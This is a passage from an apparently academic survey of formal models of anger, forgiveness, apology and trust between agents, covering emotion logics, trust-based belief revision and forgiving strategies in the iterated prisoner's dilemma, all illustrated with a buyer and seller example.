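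Bel_i Done_j:∼α (Goal_i ¬φ ∧ Idl_j (j:α) ∧ Poss_i After_j:α ¬φ) ∧ Bel_i φ

Here φ is the bad outcome, Idl_j (j:α) means that j ought to do α, and Poss_i means that i considers something possible. So the buyer is angry if it believes that the seller has just failed to ship the parts and that the buyer now has none. It must also believe that, beforehand, it wanted the parts, the seller ought to have shipped them, and shipping them might have prevented the bad outcome.

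If the buyer had trusted the seller to ship, then by definition it wanted the parts and believed that shipping would deliver them. An agent with consistent beliefs considers possible whatever it believes, so the buyer thought that shipping might work. If the buyer also believes that the seller should have shipped but did not, and that this left it without parts, then every condition for anger holds, so betrayed trust implies anger.

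However, the proof never uses the buyer's belief that the seller intended to ship. A buyer might expect the seller to keep the money but pay anyway because it has no other supplier. That buyer also meets the conditions for anger. The derivation shows that betrayed trust is sufficient for anger, but in this logic trust makes no difference to whether the buyer is angry. Under the definition of Adam and colleagues, the same buyer would not be angry, because it expected the failure.

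The derived link between distrust and gratitude is similar. Suppose the buyer believed that the seller ought to ship the parts and that they would arrive if shipped, but that the seller intended not to ship them. If the seller ships the parts and they arrive, the logic implies that the buyer is grateful. Again, the proof does not use the belief about the seller's intentions, so the buyer is just as grateful to a seller it trusted completely. People might still feel either emotion more strongly when the seller surprises them, and Bonnefon and colleagues examined this in a survey.

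### Intensity and coping

Differences of degree like this need a logic with numbers. In *A logic of emotions*, Dastani and Lorini (2012) give each possible world a degree of exceptionality, from 0 for the most plausible worlds up to some maximum. The strength of a belief is the exceptionality of the least exceptional world where the belief is false, so an agent believes something strongly if it could be false only in far-fetched circumstances. Goals also have strengths, and the intensity of an emotion combines the strengths of a belief and a goal, such as by taking their average or product. They leave the choice to the modeller.

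They define hope, fear, joy and distress about an action that the agent intends to do. An agent fears with intensity i that action a will lead to outcome l when

B^h ⟨⟨a⟩⟩l ∧ AvdG^k l ∧ Int_a, with merge(h, k) = i and h below the maximum.

This means that the agent believes with strength h that it can do a and that l will follow, wants with strength k to avoid l, and intends to do a. The modeller uses the function "merge" to combine the two strengths. If the belief has the maximum strength, the emotion is distress.

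Suppose the maximum strength of a belief or desire is 10, and the buyer intends to pay the seller in advance again. The buyer believes with strength 6 that this will leave it without parts, and it wants to avoid that outcome with strength 8. If the intensity of fear is the average of these two strengths, the buyer's fear has an intensity of 7.

Once fear or distress reaches a threshold, it may trigger coping, which changes one of the attitudes that produced the emotion. If the agent believes that another action would prevent the bad outcome, it may drop its intention. In Dastani and Lorini's example, a robot intends to move a heavy container but becomes distressed when it discovers that its battery is only half full. It can reconsider because it has enough power to move a lighter container. The buyer could likewise order from another supplier.

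If the agent sees no way to prevent the outcome, it may instead weaken its belief that the outcome will happen, or come to care less about the outcome. Dastani and Lorini call the first strategy wishful thinking. Suppose the seller is the only supplier, the threshold is 5 and each round of wishful thinking lowers the belief's strength by 2. The buyer's fear falls from 7 to 6 and then to 5, and a third round removes the belief. The buyer then pays in advance without fear, although it has received no new evidence or apology. Dastani and Lorini base these strategies on psychological theories of coping, but the designer of a purchasing agent would probably want to leave out wishful thinking.

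### Anger at a blameworthy agent

Dastani, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *Other-Condemning Anger = Blaming Accountable Agents for Unattainable Desires*, extended this approach to anger at another agent. Their main source is the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who held that anger involves blame and that blame requires both accountability and control. Agent j is accountable for φ if φ is true now and was false just before j's latest action:

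Account_j(a, φ) = φ ∧ ⟨⟨−(j, a)⟩⟩¬φ

The part with the minus sign means that j has just done a and that φ was false before. Agent i blames j if it believes that j is accountable for φ and could have kept φ false by doing something else.

In the example, suppose the parts were waiting at a depot and the buyer intended to collect them, but the seller sold them first. The buyer is angry if it wants the parts, still intends to collect them, blames the seller for making that impossible and believes it has another way to get them. The intensity of its anger combines the strength of the blame with the strength of the goal.

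The last condition comes from Lazarus's view that anger requires a workable response. It implies that a buyer whose parts were irreplaceable could blame the seller but not be angry. This seems wrong for people, who are often angry about losses that nobody can repair. Blame in this model also does not depend on standards, so a buyer would be angry even if it agreed that the hospital needed the parts more. A seller that leaves the parts in its warehouse has changed nothing, so it is hard to blame under this definition. Bonnefon and colleagues can represent that case because they allow anger at an omission.

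Dastani and colleagues also define social anger, which an agent can feel on behalf of someone else. The manager of a marketplace might be angry with the seller for harming the buyer, because one of its own goals depends on traders respecting one another's orders. To cope with this anger, the manager adopts an intention to do something it knows will end the harm, such as recovering the parts. Dastani and colleagues prove that doing so also ends the anger.

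This result is weaker than it appears, because the formula for accountability refers only to the latest event. Once the manager does anything else, the sale is no longer the latest event, and the formula for harm becomes false. Switching off a light would therefore end the harm and the anger, just as recovering the parts would. To fix this, the formula for accountability would have to cover earlier events.

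### What forgiving would change

The definitions of anger by Adam and colleagues and by Bonnefon and colleagues have the same limitation, because Done_j:α means that j has *just* done α. When the buyer needs parts again a week later, it is not angry under any of the three definitions, so it has nothing left to forgive.

A modeller could replace "has just done" with "did at some time", but forgiveness would still be difficult to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes forgiving as acknowledging a wrong yet moving past it. In these logics, anger consists entirely of beliefs, desires, standards and, for Dastani and colleagues, intentions, so a buyer stops being angry only if one of these changes. If it no longer believes that the seller sold the parts, it has forgotten the sale or corrected a mistaken belief. If it no longer thinks the sale was wrong, it has found a justification.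 If it gets parts elsewhere and is no longer distressed, it still reproaches the seller.

One solution would be to define anger as including a belief in Hieronymi's threatening message, such as "I may treat you like this". An apology could then remove that belief while the buyer still believed that the seller did wrong. None of these three logics includes such a belief, and forgiveness is not among the 22 emotions. The designers who modeled forgiveness started from the decision to forgive.

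### Weighing the offence, the apology and the past

*Reinventing Forgiveness* (Vasalou and Pitt, 2005) presents a model of forgiveness for online communities, designed to work alongside trust and reputation systems. The setting is a distance-learning course where students depend on one another for shared assignments. A personal software agent advises each student on whether to forgive, but the student decides. For example, when Nick hands in poor work, Lidia's agent reminds her that she has benefited from working with him, that this is his first offence and that she once did something similar.

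In their definition, a victim forgives by giving up the urge to retaliate against or avoid the offender and taking a constructive attitude instead. The victim starts with a negative attitude, and the model adds up four kinds of motives for changing it.

| Heading | Facts that enter the decision |
|---|---|
| The offence | How severe it was, whether it was intentional, and the offender's record |
| Repair | Whether the offender has apologised and whether it has made amends |
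| Relationship | What the victim has gained and lost from dealing with the offender |
| Empathy | Whether the offender visibly acknowledges the offence, whether the two have dealt with each other before, how easily the victim is embarrassed, and whether it has done something similar |

Vasalou and Pitt treat each fact as either high or low. Each combination of facts under a heading has a space for a percentage that represents how far it favours forgiveness. The offence carries the most weight and also affects the other three percentages because, they argue, a sincere apology may be enough after a minor offence but not after a serious one. This does not quite fit one of their earlier rules, under which the victim forgives if the offender apologises, makes sufficient amends or does both. Taken literally, that rule makes an apology sufficient for any offence.

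Vasalou and Pitt left all 56 percentages blank and did not give exact weights for the four headings. They cite an experiment in which people agreed less about how to weigh the facts when judging forgiveness than when judging blame. Communities also differ in what they count as a serious offence, so Vasalou and Pitt planned to survey members and use their ratings to fill in the percentages for the offence.

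The model can still be applied to the seller's apology using invented figures. In this example, the offence has a weight of 0.4, the other headings have a weight of 0.2 each, and the buyer's agent recommends forgiveness at 50 per cent or more. The seller has been reliable for years, but this time it deliberately sold the parts to someone else.

| What happened | Offence | Repair | Relationship | Empathy | Total |
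|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold elsewhere, no apology | 30 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 36 |
| Sold elsewhere, apology | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 46 |
| Sold elsewhere, apology and replacement parts | 30 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| Flood, no apology | 70 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 60 |

The apology raises the total because it counts as repair and also shows that the seller acknowledges the offence. With these figures, the apology alone is not quite enough, but an apology with replacement parts is. Different figures would give a different answer, so the model cannot yet predict whether the buyer returns, but it predicts the direction of each effect, which an experimenter could test.

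The flood gets the highest total even though the seller did nothing wrong. The model counts lack of intent as a reason to forgive, so an excuse and a good apology can produce the same recommendation. The total alone does not distinguish forgiving the seller from excusing it, although the separate facts do.

Vasalou and Pitt say explicitly that forgiving does not require the victim to forget the offence, condone it, trust the offender again or stop holding the offender accountable. Consistent with this, their model keeps a forgiven offence on the seller's record, which makes the seller's next offence look worse. They do not specify whether an excused failure also stays on the record. If it does, the failure caused by the flood would count against the seller the next time it fails.

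They argue for including forgiveness because a reputation system that only records ratings gives offenders no way to make up for what they did. They cite psychological research in which offenders who were forgiven tried to make amends, while punishment for an unintended offence provoked anger and reduced compliance. A seller that loses its reputation over an honest mistake might leave the market. They acknowledge that undeserved forgiveness could encourage bad behaviour and that users might manipulate the system.

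### Regret, forgiveness and the trust score

In *Examining trust, forgiveness and regret as computational constructs*, Marsh and Briggs (2009) extended Marsh's formulas for trust to include regret and forgiveness. They wanted a version that artificial agents could compute. They also had in mind security for ambient intelligence (computers built into everyday surroundings), where users need to understand what a system is doing.

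In *And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter on his model, Marsh describes regret and forgiveness as tools for working out how trust rises and falls. In the simplest version of the rule, agent x's trust in y after an experience is

new T_x(y) = old T_x(y) ± f(I_x(α))

where I_x(α) is the importance of the situation. Trust rises after a good experience and falls after a bad one, and it changes more when more depends on the outcome. Marsh leaves the function f open. He cites research by Jonker and colleagues (2004) in which trust reached its highest level after two good experiences and turned negative after two or three bad ones.

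Suppose the buyer's trust in the seller is 0.6, an order has an importance of 0.5, and f multiplies importance by 0.4. The missed delivery lowers trust by 0.2, to 0.4, and a successful delivery of the same importance raises it back to 0.6. Another failure would then lower it by 0.2, just as the first did. A buyer that kept only this number would have reset a score, but it would have no belief that the seller had done wrong and could not treat the next failure as a second offence.

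Marsh's realist, which averages its past experiences, would keep the failure only as a low number, with no record of the cause. The rule also has no term for an apology, so a designer would need to add one or let the apology change f.

Marsh's comments on tit-for-tat suggest that he uses "forgiveness" in the game theorists' sense. He says the strategy's trust could be described as rising to the maximum after a good experience and falling to the minimum after a bad one. He calls it very forgiving because a single cooperative round restores its trust.

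He defends simple formulas by arguing that a trust model is of little use to people who cannot understand it. He also calls himself a functionalist, meaning he cares less about how a system works than about whether it behaves as expected. By that standard, a score is adequate if the buyer stops and resumes ordering at sensible times. But the score is not enough when sensible behaviour depends on why it fell, such as when the buyer must decide whether to accept an apology or a flood report.

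### What an apology expresses

In Vasalou and Pitt's model, an apology is either present or absent. *The face of emotions* (Guiraud, Longin and colleagues, 2011) defines what an agent must express for its message to count as an apology. It builds on speech act theory, which treats utterances as actions, such as promising or ordering. Thanking and apologising are expressives, which are speech acts that express a psychological state.

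In their logic, Exp_i,j,H φ means that agent i has expressed φ to agent j in front of an audience H. Another operator represents responsibility. Resp_i φ means that φ is true and that i could have prevented it, given what everyone else did. Agent i apologises to j for φ when

Exp_i,j,H Sadness_i (Goal_j ¬φ ∧ φ) ∧ Exp_i,j,H Bel_i Resp_i φ

where being sad about something means believing it and wanting it not to be true. To apologise for the missing parts, the seller must express sadness that the buyer wanted the parts and does not have them. It must also express a belief that it could have prevented this. If a flood stopped the van and the seller expresses only sadness, it is saying that it is sorry for the buyer, which is a separate speech act in this logic.

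The definition does not require the seller to admit wrongdoing. Guiraud and colleagues define guilt as believing oneself responsible for something that violates one's own ideals, and they treat expressing guilt as a separate act. So a seller could apologise by writing, "We are sorry that you have no parts. We could have sent them, but we had a better offer." This would do little to reassure the buyer about the next order. On Hieronymi's account, an apology should withdraw the threatening message, but this one repeats it. A definition that included guilt would come closer to that account, although the seller would still not have committed itself to behaving differently.

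The definition of responsibility is also very broad, covering both the seller's decision to sell the parts twice and the buyer's unlucky choice of supplier. The buyer is responsible for having no parts because it could have ordered from someone else. If it realises this, it feels regret, which Guiraud and colleagues define as believing oneself responsible for something one did not want.

Guiraud and colleagues do not define an act of forgiving, so their logic does not determine how the buyer should respond. The apology does not remove any of the buyer's beliefs about the offence. It supports the belief that the seller was responsible, because the seller has now said so.

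Guiraud and colleagues follow the philosopher John Searle, who held that an insincere apology is still an apology, so the logic allows an agent to express a state that it does not have. When the seller apologises, the buyer believes that the seller has *expressed* sadness and responsibility, but does not necessarily believe that the seller is sad or responsible. A dishonest seller can send the same message as a sincere one, unless apologising leaves it worse off. Before the apology can affect the buyer's other beliefs, the buyer has to decide how far to trust what the seller tells it.

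## Belief revision: how trust in a source changes what an agent believes

Suppose the seller writes that a flood closed the road. This helps the seller only if the buyer believes it, and the buyer may already believe, for example, that the seller sold the parts to another customer. Belief revision is the theory of how a rational agent changes its beliefs when it receives new information, including information that contradicts them.

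### The standard theory

Most research on the subject builds on a theory that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, called AGM after their initials. In AGM, an agent has a belief set, a set of statements that includes everything that follows logically from them. It also has a plausibility ordering over states. A state makes each basic statement either true or false, so two basic statements give four states. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible states. When it learns that a statement φ is true, it sets aside the states where φ is false and believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible remaining states.

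Suppose the buyer considers two statements, "there was a flood" and "the seller sold the parts elsewhere". It finds a sale without a flood most plausible, followed by a flood without a sale. If it learns that there was a flood, it stops believing that the seller sold the parts elsewhere, although both could have happened. A more suspicious buyer might rank a flood with a sale above a flood without one. That buyer would accept the flood and still blame the seller. So whether an excuse works depends on how the buyer ranks the possibilities as well as on the facts.

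AGM consists of eight postulates, or conditions that rational revision must satisfy, which Camargo (2026) explains informally in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*. One of them allows the agent's beliefs to become contradictory only if the new statement is a logical falsehood. Another, called Success, requires the agent to believe the new statement after revising. This is reasonable if the buyer has seen the flooded road for itself. But if the new statements come from the seller's messages, the buyer has to believe every excuse and promise, however many earlier ones turned out to be false.

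An agent could ignore some reports entirely. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) develops operators that give up Success and leave the agent's beliefs unchanged when a report would destabilise them. But when only part of a report is credible, an agent that ignores the whole report loses the credible part.

### The doctor and the diamond

Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, keep the AGM procedure but weaken the report first. The trustor divides the states into cells, and puts two states in different cells if it trusts the source to tell them apart. When a report arrives, the trustor finds all the states where the report is true and adds every other state in the same cells. It then revises as usual, using this wider set. If Π(s) is the cell that contains state s, the wider set is

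Π[φ] = the union of Π(s) for every state s where φ is true

and the trustor believes whatever is true in the most plausible states in Π[φ].

In one example, a patient who has difficulty breathing visits a doctor while wearing a necklace with a jewel. The doctor says that the patient has a viral infection and that the jewel is not a diamond. The patient trusts the doctor to tell sick people from healthy ones, but not diamonds from other stones.

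| State | Cell | Plausibility to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, diamond | Healthy | Highest |
| Sick, diamond | Sick | Middle |
| Healthy, not a diamond | Healthy | Middle |
| Sick, not a diamond | Sick | Lowest |

The patient therefore initially believes that they are healthy and that the jewel is a diamond. Booth and Hunter work out the effect of three possible reports.

| The doctor reports | States after widening | The patient then believes |
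|---|---|---|
| Sick | Both sick states | Sick, diamond |
| Not a diamond | All four states | Healthy, diamond |
| Sick and not a diamond | Both sick states | Sick, diamond |

The second report changes nothing, because each cell contains a state where the jewel is not a diamond. The third report is true only in the state "sick, not a diamond", but widening adds "sick, diamond", which the patient finds more plausible. The patient therefore accepts the diagnosis but disregards the remark about the jewel. Under ordinary AGM revision, the patient would believe both.

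If all the states are in one cell, no report has any effect. If every state has its own cell, the method is the same as AGM. The cells do not have to match subjects such as health and jewellery. For example, the buyer might trust a neighbour to know whether at least one of two vans left the warehouse, but not which ones. If the neighbour says that both left, the buyer should conclude only that at least one did.

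### What replaces Success

Booth and Hunter replace Success with a weaker postulate called Proxy Success. For any report, there must be some statement ψ that follows from the report, that the trustor believes afterwards, and that would have had exactly the same effect if the source had reported it instead. When the doctor reports "sick and not a diamond", ψ is "sick". If the trustor doesn't trust the source on anything, ψ can be a logical truth, which carries no information.

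They also prove a representation theorem, which shows that nine postulates exactly describe their method. One is Proxy Success. Another requires that the result of a report "φ or ψ" match the result of reporting φ, match the result of reporting ψ, or consist of the beliefs that those two results share. Every combination of a plausibility ordering and a division into cells satisfies all nine. Conversely, if an agent's responses to reports satisfy all nine, some ordering and some division into cells would produce those responses.

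The proof also shows how to recover the cells from the agent's responses. Two states are in the same cell if the agent would end up with the same beliefs whichever of them the source reported. An experimenter could therefore, in principle, discover what an agent trusts a source about without asking the agent, but would have to restore the agent's original beliefs before each new report, which is easier with a program than with a person.

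### How a source can gain by misreporting

A source may want the trustor to believe something that the trustor would not accept if the source said it directly. Booth and Hunter call a revision method manipulable if the source can sometimes produce that belief by saying something else, and they prove that their own method is manipulable.

One example is a lamp that is bright with two working batteries, dim with one and dark with none. An agent supplies one battery and its adversary supplies the other. The adversary tests the lamp in private and reports back. The agent trusts the adversary to tell bright, dim and dark apart, so the possible states fall into three cells, "both work", "exactly one works" and "neither works". The agent believes that its own battery works and has no opinion about the other.

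If the adversary says, "My battery works," the agent is not convinced, because the adversary may have seen a dim light and assumed that its own battery was responsible. In the model, widening the report adds the state where only the agent's battery works, which the agent finds as plausible as the state where both work. But if the adversary says, "Both batteries work," the agent believes it, because the state where both work has a cell to itself. An adversary that wants to convince the agent that its own battery works should therefore claim that both work, whatever it saw. The agent would also believe an adversary that said its own battery was dead.

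Booth and Hunter consider this "neither surprising nor undesirable", because trusting a source to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. They also prove that a source that wants the trustor to believe φ can never gain by reporting the vaguer "φ or ψ". But the agent's response to the stronger claim is sensible only if the adversary is honest, and the cells represent what the trustor thinks the source can distinguish, not whether it is honest.

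This is a serious limitation for the buyer. The seller knows best whether it sold the parts to someone else, so a buyer that judges only expertise should put "sold" and "not sold" in different cells. It will then believe the seller's denial as readily as its confession. Under the theory, a trustor that takes a source's word on a statement at face value must do the same for the statement's negation. A sensible buyer would doubt the denial more, because a seller has an obvious motive to deny the sale and little motive to invent it.

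### Learning from a source's record

Booth and Hunter take the cells as given, but Hunter and Tadey (2022), in *Trust Graphs for Belief Revision*, derive them from the source's past reports. A trust graph gives each pair of states a weight that represents how strongly the trustor trusts the source to tell the two states apart. When the source reports φ, the weight of every pair in which φ is true in only one of the two states rises by 1 if the report is correct and falls by 1 if it turns out to be false.

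To turn the graph into cells, the trustor chooses a threshold and puts two states in the same cell if the distance between them is no greater than the threshold. To find this distance, the trustor notes the largest weight on each route between the two states and takes the smallest of these, which may be less than the weight on the direct link. Measuring distance this way ensures that the cells never overlap.

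*A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) gives the example of a radio announcer who reports on sunshine and humidity. The weight between any sunny state and any state without sun is 4. The weight between sunny-and-humid and sunny-and-dry is 2, and the weight between the two states without sun is 0. With a threshold of 3, the states form two cells, sunny and not sunny, so the listener believes the announcer about sunshine but not about humidity.

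If the announcer then wrongly reports sunshine, each weight of 4 falls to 3 and is no longer above the threshold. All four states merge into one cell, and the listener stops believing the announcer about anything. One correct report of sunshine raises the weights to 4 again and restores the original cells. Trust would last longer with a better record. After ten correct reports of sunshine, the weights would be 14, and it would take eleven false reports to merge the cells.

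Hunter and Tadey prove that a false report never increases trust in the source on that topic and a correct one never reduces it. They offer the steps of 1 only as an illustration, and their software, T-BEL, accepts other rules. But in its current form, the rule gives a source as much credit for reporting something obvious as for something only it could know. For example, a seller could build a good record on deliveries by reporting each one after the buyer had received it.

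With a threshold, the strength of the trustor's existing beliefs makes no difference. Hunter and Tadey therefore also provide a method that weighs belief against trust. In one example, an agent outside a building believes the light is on in room A and off in room B. An agent inside, who doesn't always know which room it is in, reports the opposite. Each state's score is its initial implausibility plus its distance from the reported state.

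| Lights on | Implausibility | Distance from the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The two lowest scores are equal, so the agent outside concludes that exactly one light is on but cannot tell which. With a threshold of 3, it would have kept its original belief.

All these methods are slow for large problems. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case. A trust graph makes revision harder because it needs a weight for every pair of states. T-BEL can quickly build a graph for ten basic statements, but revising beliefs with it takes too long to be practical.

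Hunter (2024), in *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief*, uses a simpler measure that gives each source one number. Lower numbers mean more trust, and the trustor trusts any source at 0 or below. Hunter proves that only two quantities are left to choose under seven postulates, which require, among other things, that trust change by the same amount for every source. The two quantities are how much trust a source gains from an accurate report and how much it loses from an inaccurate one.

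In Hunter's example, an investigator trusts Juan, whose score is −1, but not Alma, whose score is 1. Alma reports that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan denies both, and then the investigator finds a crowbar. If this moves each score by 2, Juan's rises to 1 and Alma's falls to −1. The investigator now trusts Alma and accepts her whole earlier report, including the forced door. If Juan had started at −3, he would have remained trusted after this one mistake, and the investigator would have believed him about the door.

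The investigator never checked the door, so it accepted an unconfirmed detail because another detail was confirmed. A dishonest seller could exploit this by reporting a real flood along with a false claim that the parts were on the van. Under Hunter's definition, a report is accurate if it is consistent with what the trustor observes. The accompanying software is stricter and rewards a source only if the observation implies the whole report. Under that rule, Alma would gain no trust from the crowbar.

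### Combining several sources

In *Joint Trust for Belief Revision*, Hunter and Booth (2023) consider groups of sources. In their example, one zookeeper watches a sick animal on the first day and another watches it on the second. The manager should believe the second keeper's report that the animal has eaten, but not a report that it hasn't, because it may have eaten on the first day. If the two keepers jointly report that it hasn't eaten, the manager should believe them.

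The trustor has a list of the sentences on which it trusts each source, instead of cells. It revises its beliefs by the strongest sentence on the list that follows from the source's report. So if it trusts a source only on p and the source reports "p and q", it revises by p. Unlike cells, a list can include a sentence without its negation, as the zookeeper example requires. The buyer could therefore believe the seller's confessions but not its denials, although Hunter and Booth intend the lists to represent a source's knowledge, not its honesty.

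A group's list consists of the sentences on its members' lists, which gives the wrong answer for the zoo. Each keeper's list contains only "the animal has eaten", so the joint list does too. When the keepers jointly report that the animal has not eaten, nothing on the list follows from their report, so the manager has no basis for believing it. Hunter and Booth acknowledge that their framework does not capture every intuition about joint trust, such as the intuition that a doctor and a chef together should know more about a dish's nutritional value than either does alone.

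In the zoo example, a modeller could list "it did not eat on the first day" for one keeper and "it did not eat on the second day" for the other, and let the group's list include combinations of its members' sentences. The buyer would need the same addition to excuse the seller if the warehouse confirmed that the parts left and the road authority confirmed the flood.

Sources can also contradict each other. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) introduced distances between states partly to ensure that the trustor believes the most trusted report. Booth and Hunter later outlined a procedure for handling such conflicts, in which the trustor gradually merges the cells for both sources, starting with the distinctions it trusts least, until the widened reports are compatible.

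### When trusted data are false

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce two explosions at the White House. Two minutes later the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 0.95 per cent, and one former trader blamed automated trading programs that monitor the news. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) uses this case to introduce a logic in which agents form beliefs from public data that may be wrong.

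The logic has two main operators. [X]φ means that φ is true once the data X are public. B_X^T φ means that an agent believes φ when it trusts the data T and has access to the data X. The formula B_X^T φ is true at a world w when φ is true in every world that matches w on X and on all public data, and in which all the data in T are trustworthy.

Jiang and colleagues use three possible worlds for the example. In the first, the White House is safe and the tweet is about a wedding. In the second, which is the actual world, the White House is safe and the tweet falsely reports explosions. In the third, the tweet correctly reports explosions. The tweet is trustworthy in the first and third worlds. Once it is public, a trading program can rule out the first world because the tweet would have been different. If the program trusts the tweet, it also rules out the second, even though that is the actual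 world. Only the third remains, so the program believes that the economy is about to decline.

Public announcement logic, the usual logic for such cases, allows only true announcements, so it cannot represent the tweet this way. The new logic can also express that the hackers, knowing what the tweet would say, could predict what people who trusted the agency would believe. A similar formula could describe a seller that sends a false delivery notice because it knows how the buyer will react.

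Jiang and colleagues prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that the axioms prove all and only the formulas that are true in every model. The main new axiom connects announcements with beliefs:

[Y]B_X^T φ ↔ B_{X∪Y}^T [Y]φ

The axiom's left side describes what an agent with data X believes after Y becomes public. Its right side describes what an agent that already has both X and Y believes will be true after Y becomes public. The axiom states that these always agree. Model checking for this logic takes polynomial time.

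However, the logic does not specify how trust should change. Suppose the buyer trusts both the seller's message that the parts have left and the carrier's record that they have not. Both cannot be trustworthy in the same world, so the buyer believes every statement, including contradictions. Jiang and colleagues note that such an agent must change what it trusts, but they leave the method outside the scope of their work.

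### From broken promises and apologies to trust

None of these systems treats promises differently from other statements. A modeller can enter "the parts will arrive on Friday" as a report, and if the parts don't arrive, a trust graph lowers the buyer's trust in the seller's later statements about delivery. But the buyer might stop believing the seller's delivery dates and still expect the seller to ship eventually. The graph does not use the seller's past failures to predict what the seller will do next. Like Marsh's score, it also treats a delivery missed because of a flood the same as one missed because of a theft.

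In *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, Bergstra and Burgess (2014) describe a promise as lasting until the promiser keeps, breaks or withdraws it, or until it becomes outdated. In their account, an agent trusts a promiser less after observing a broken promise and more after observing a kept one. They separate promises from obligations to keep agents autonomous, so a seller can break a promise and lose trust without violating any obligation. The buyer would then have a reason to buy elsewhere but might have nothing to forgive.

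In a trust graph, a seller can restore the trust it lost by breaking a promise if it admits that it broke it. When the parts fail to arrive on Friday, the seller's promise counts as a false report, which lowers certain weights by 1. If the seller then admits that the parts did not arrive on Friday, the admission counts as a correct report, which raises the same weights by 1. A seller that broke every promise and admitted it each time would never lose the buyer's trust. Hunter's version can avoid this if the modeller makes the loss from an inaccurate report larger than the gain from an accurate one.

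Otherwise, trust recovers only through further accurate reports. Hunter proves that any source can regain trust after a finite number of such reports. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), several language models regained some trust in a partner that failed early but was reliable afterwards.

An apology could also restore trust through its content. If the seller adds that it will deliver next time and the buyer believes it is sincere, the buyer regains the belief about the seller's intention that occurrent trust requires. AGM revision would produce this belief immediately, because of Success. Booth and Hunter's method would usually produce it too, since the seller is the best authority on its own intentions. But the buyer needs a way to judge whether the seller is sincere, and none of these systems provides one. Even Hunter's measure of reliability, which a lie can lower, does not distinguish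 a lie from an honest mistake.

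## Game theory: tolerating errors and payoffs that depend on beliefs

A buyer that cannot tell whether an apology is sincere still has to decide whether to order again. Some game theorists look for a rule that a player can follow without working out what the other player is thinking. The rule should resume cooperation often enough for it to survive honest mistakes, but rarely enough to discourage cheating. Others include emotions such as guilt in the payoffs, which can give a seller a reason to keep its word even when nobody can punish it.

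### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

One mistake leaves two tit-for-tat players taking turns defecting, as in the earlier example of a lost shipment. Here the seller mistakenly fails to ship in round 2.

| Round | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake |
| 3 | Defects, copying round 2 | Cooperates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects, copying round 3 |
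| 5 | Defects, copying round 4 | Cooperates |

Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) describe such a pair as trapped in this cycle until the next mistake. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until another mistake. When every move is equally likely to go wrong, the pair spends a quarter of the time cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter in mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player then averages 2.25 a round, the same as if both chose each move by tossing a coin. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average in the long run, because the mistakes that would restore cooperation become rarer too.

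Strategies that never forgive are even more fragile. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, so a single mistake ends cooperation. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares it with limited retaliation, which punishes only for a while. The players prepare their moves in advance and have opportunities to revise them until a deadline. In one case, they make mistakes at 2 per cent of these opportunities. The paper concludes that forgiveness is crucial for correcting errors.

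Tit-for-two-tats is more tolerant. It retaliates only after two defections in a row (*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, 2016), so one lost shipment no longer starts a cycle of retaliation. But a seller that knows the rule can default on every second order, alternating between payoffs of 5 and 3 for an average of 4, while the buyer averages 1.5.

### How much a strategy can afford to forgive

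Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, makes forgiveness random. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after the other player defects. A seller facing this strategy can't count on any particular defection going unpunished, but it will still defect if g is too high.

To find the limit, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. In Axelrod's tournaments these were 5, 3, 1 and 0. A generous buyer reacts only to the seller's last move, so any long sequence of moves by the seller breaks down into steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation between the two. If neither steady defection nor alternation earns the seller more than R a round on average, no mixture of the three does.

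A seller that always defects meets cooperation with probability g, so steady defection doesn't pay if

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, which means g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

A seller that alternates earns T whenever it defects, because it cooperated the round before. In the next round it cooperates, and earns R if the buyer forgives and S if not. Alternation doesn't pay if

(T + gR + (1 − g)S)/2 ≤ R, which means g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

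The buyer has to satisfy both conditions, so the largest safe value of g is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The egttools software library for evolutionary game theory uses the same formula. With Axelrod's payoffs, the alternation limit is 1/3 and the steady-defection limit is 1/2, so the buyer can forgive up to a third of defections. At exactly a third, the seller earns as much by alternating as by cooperating, so a cautious buyer would forgive slightly fewer.

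After one mistake, two generous players who each forgive a defection with probability g = 1/3 retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives. If errors reverse 1 per cent of moves, they cooperate about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two tit-for-tat players. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves more generally that if two players use strategies that never let the other average more than R, and each sometimes cooperates after a defection, they can only settle into mutual cooperation.

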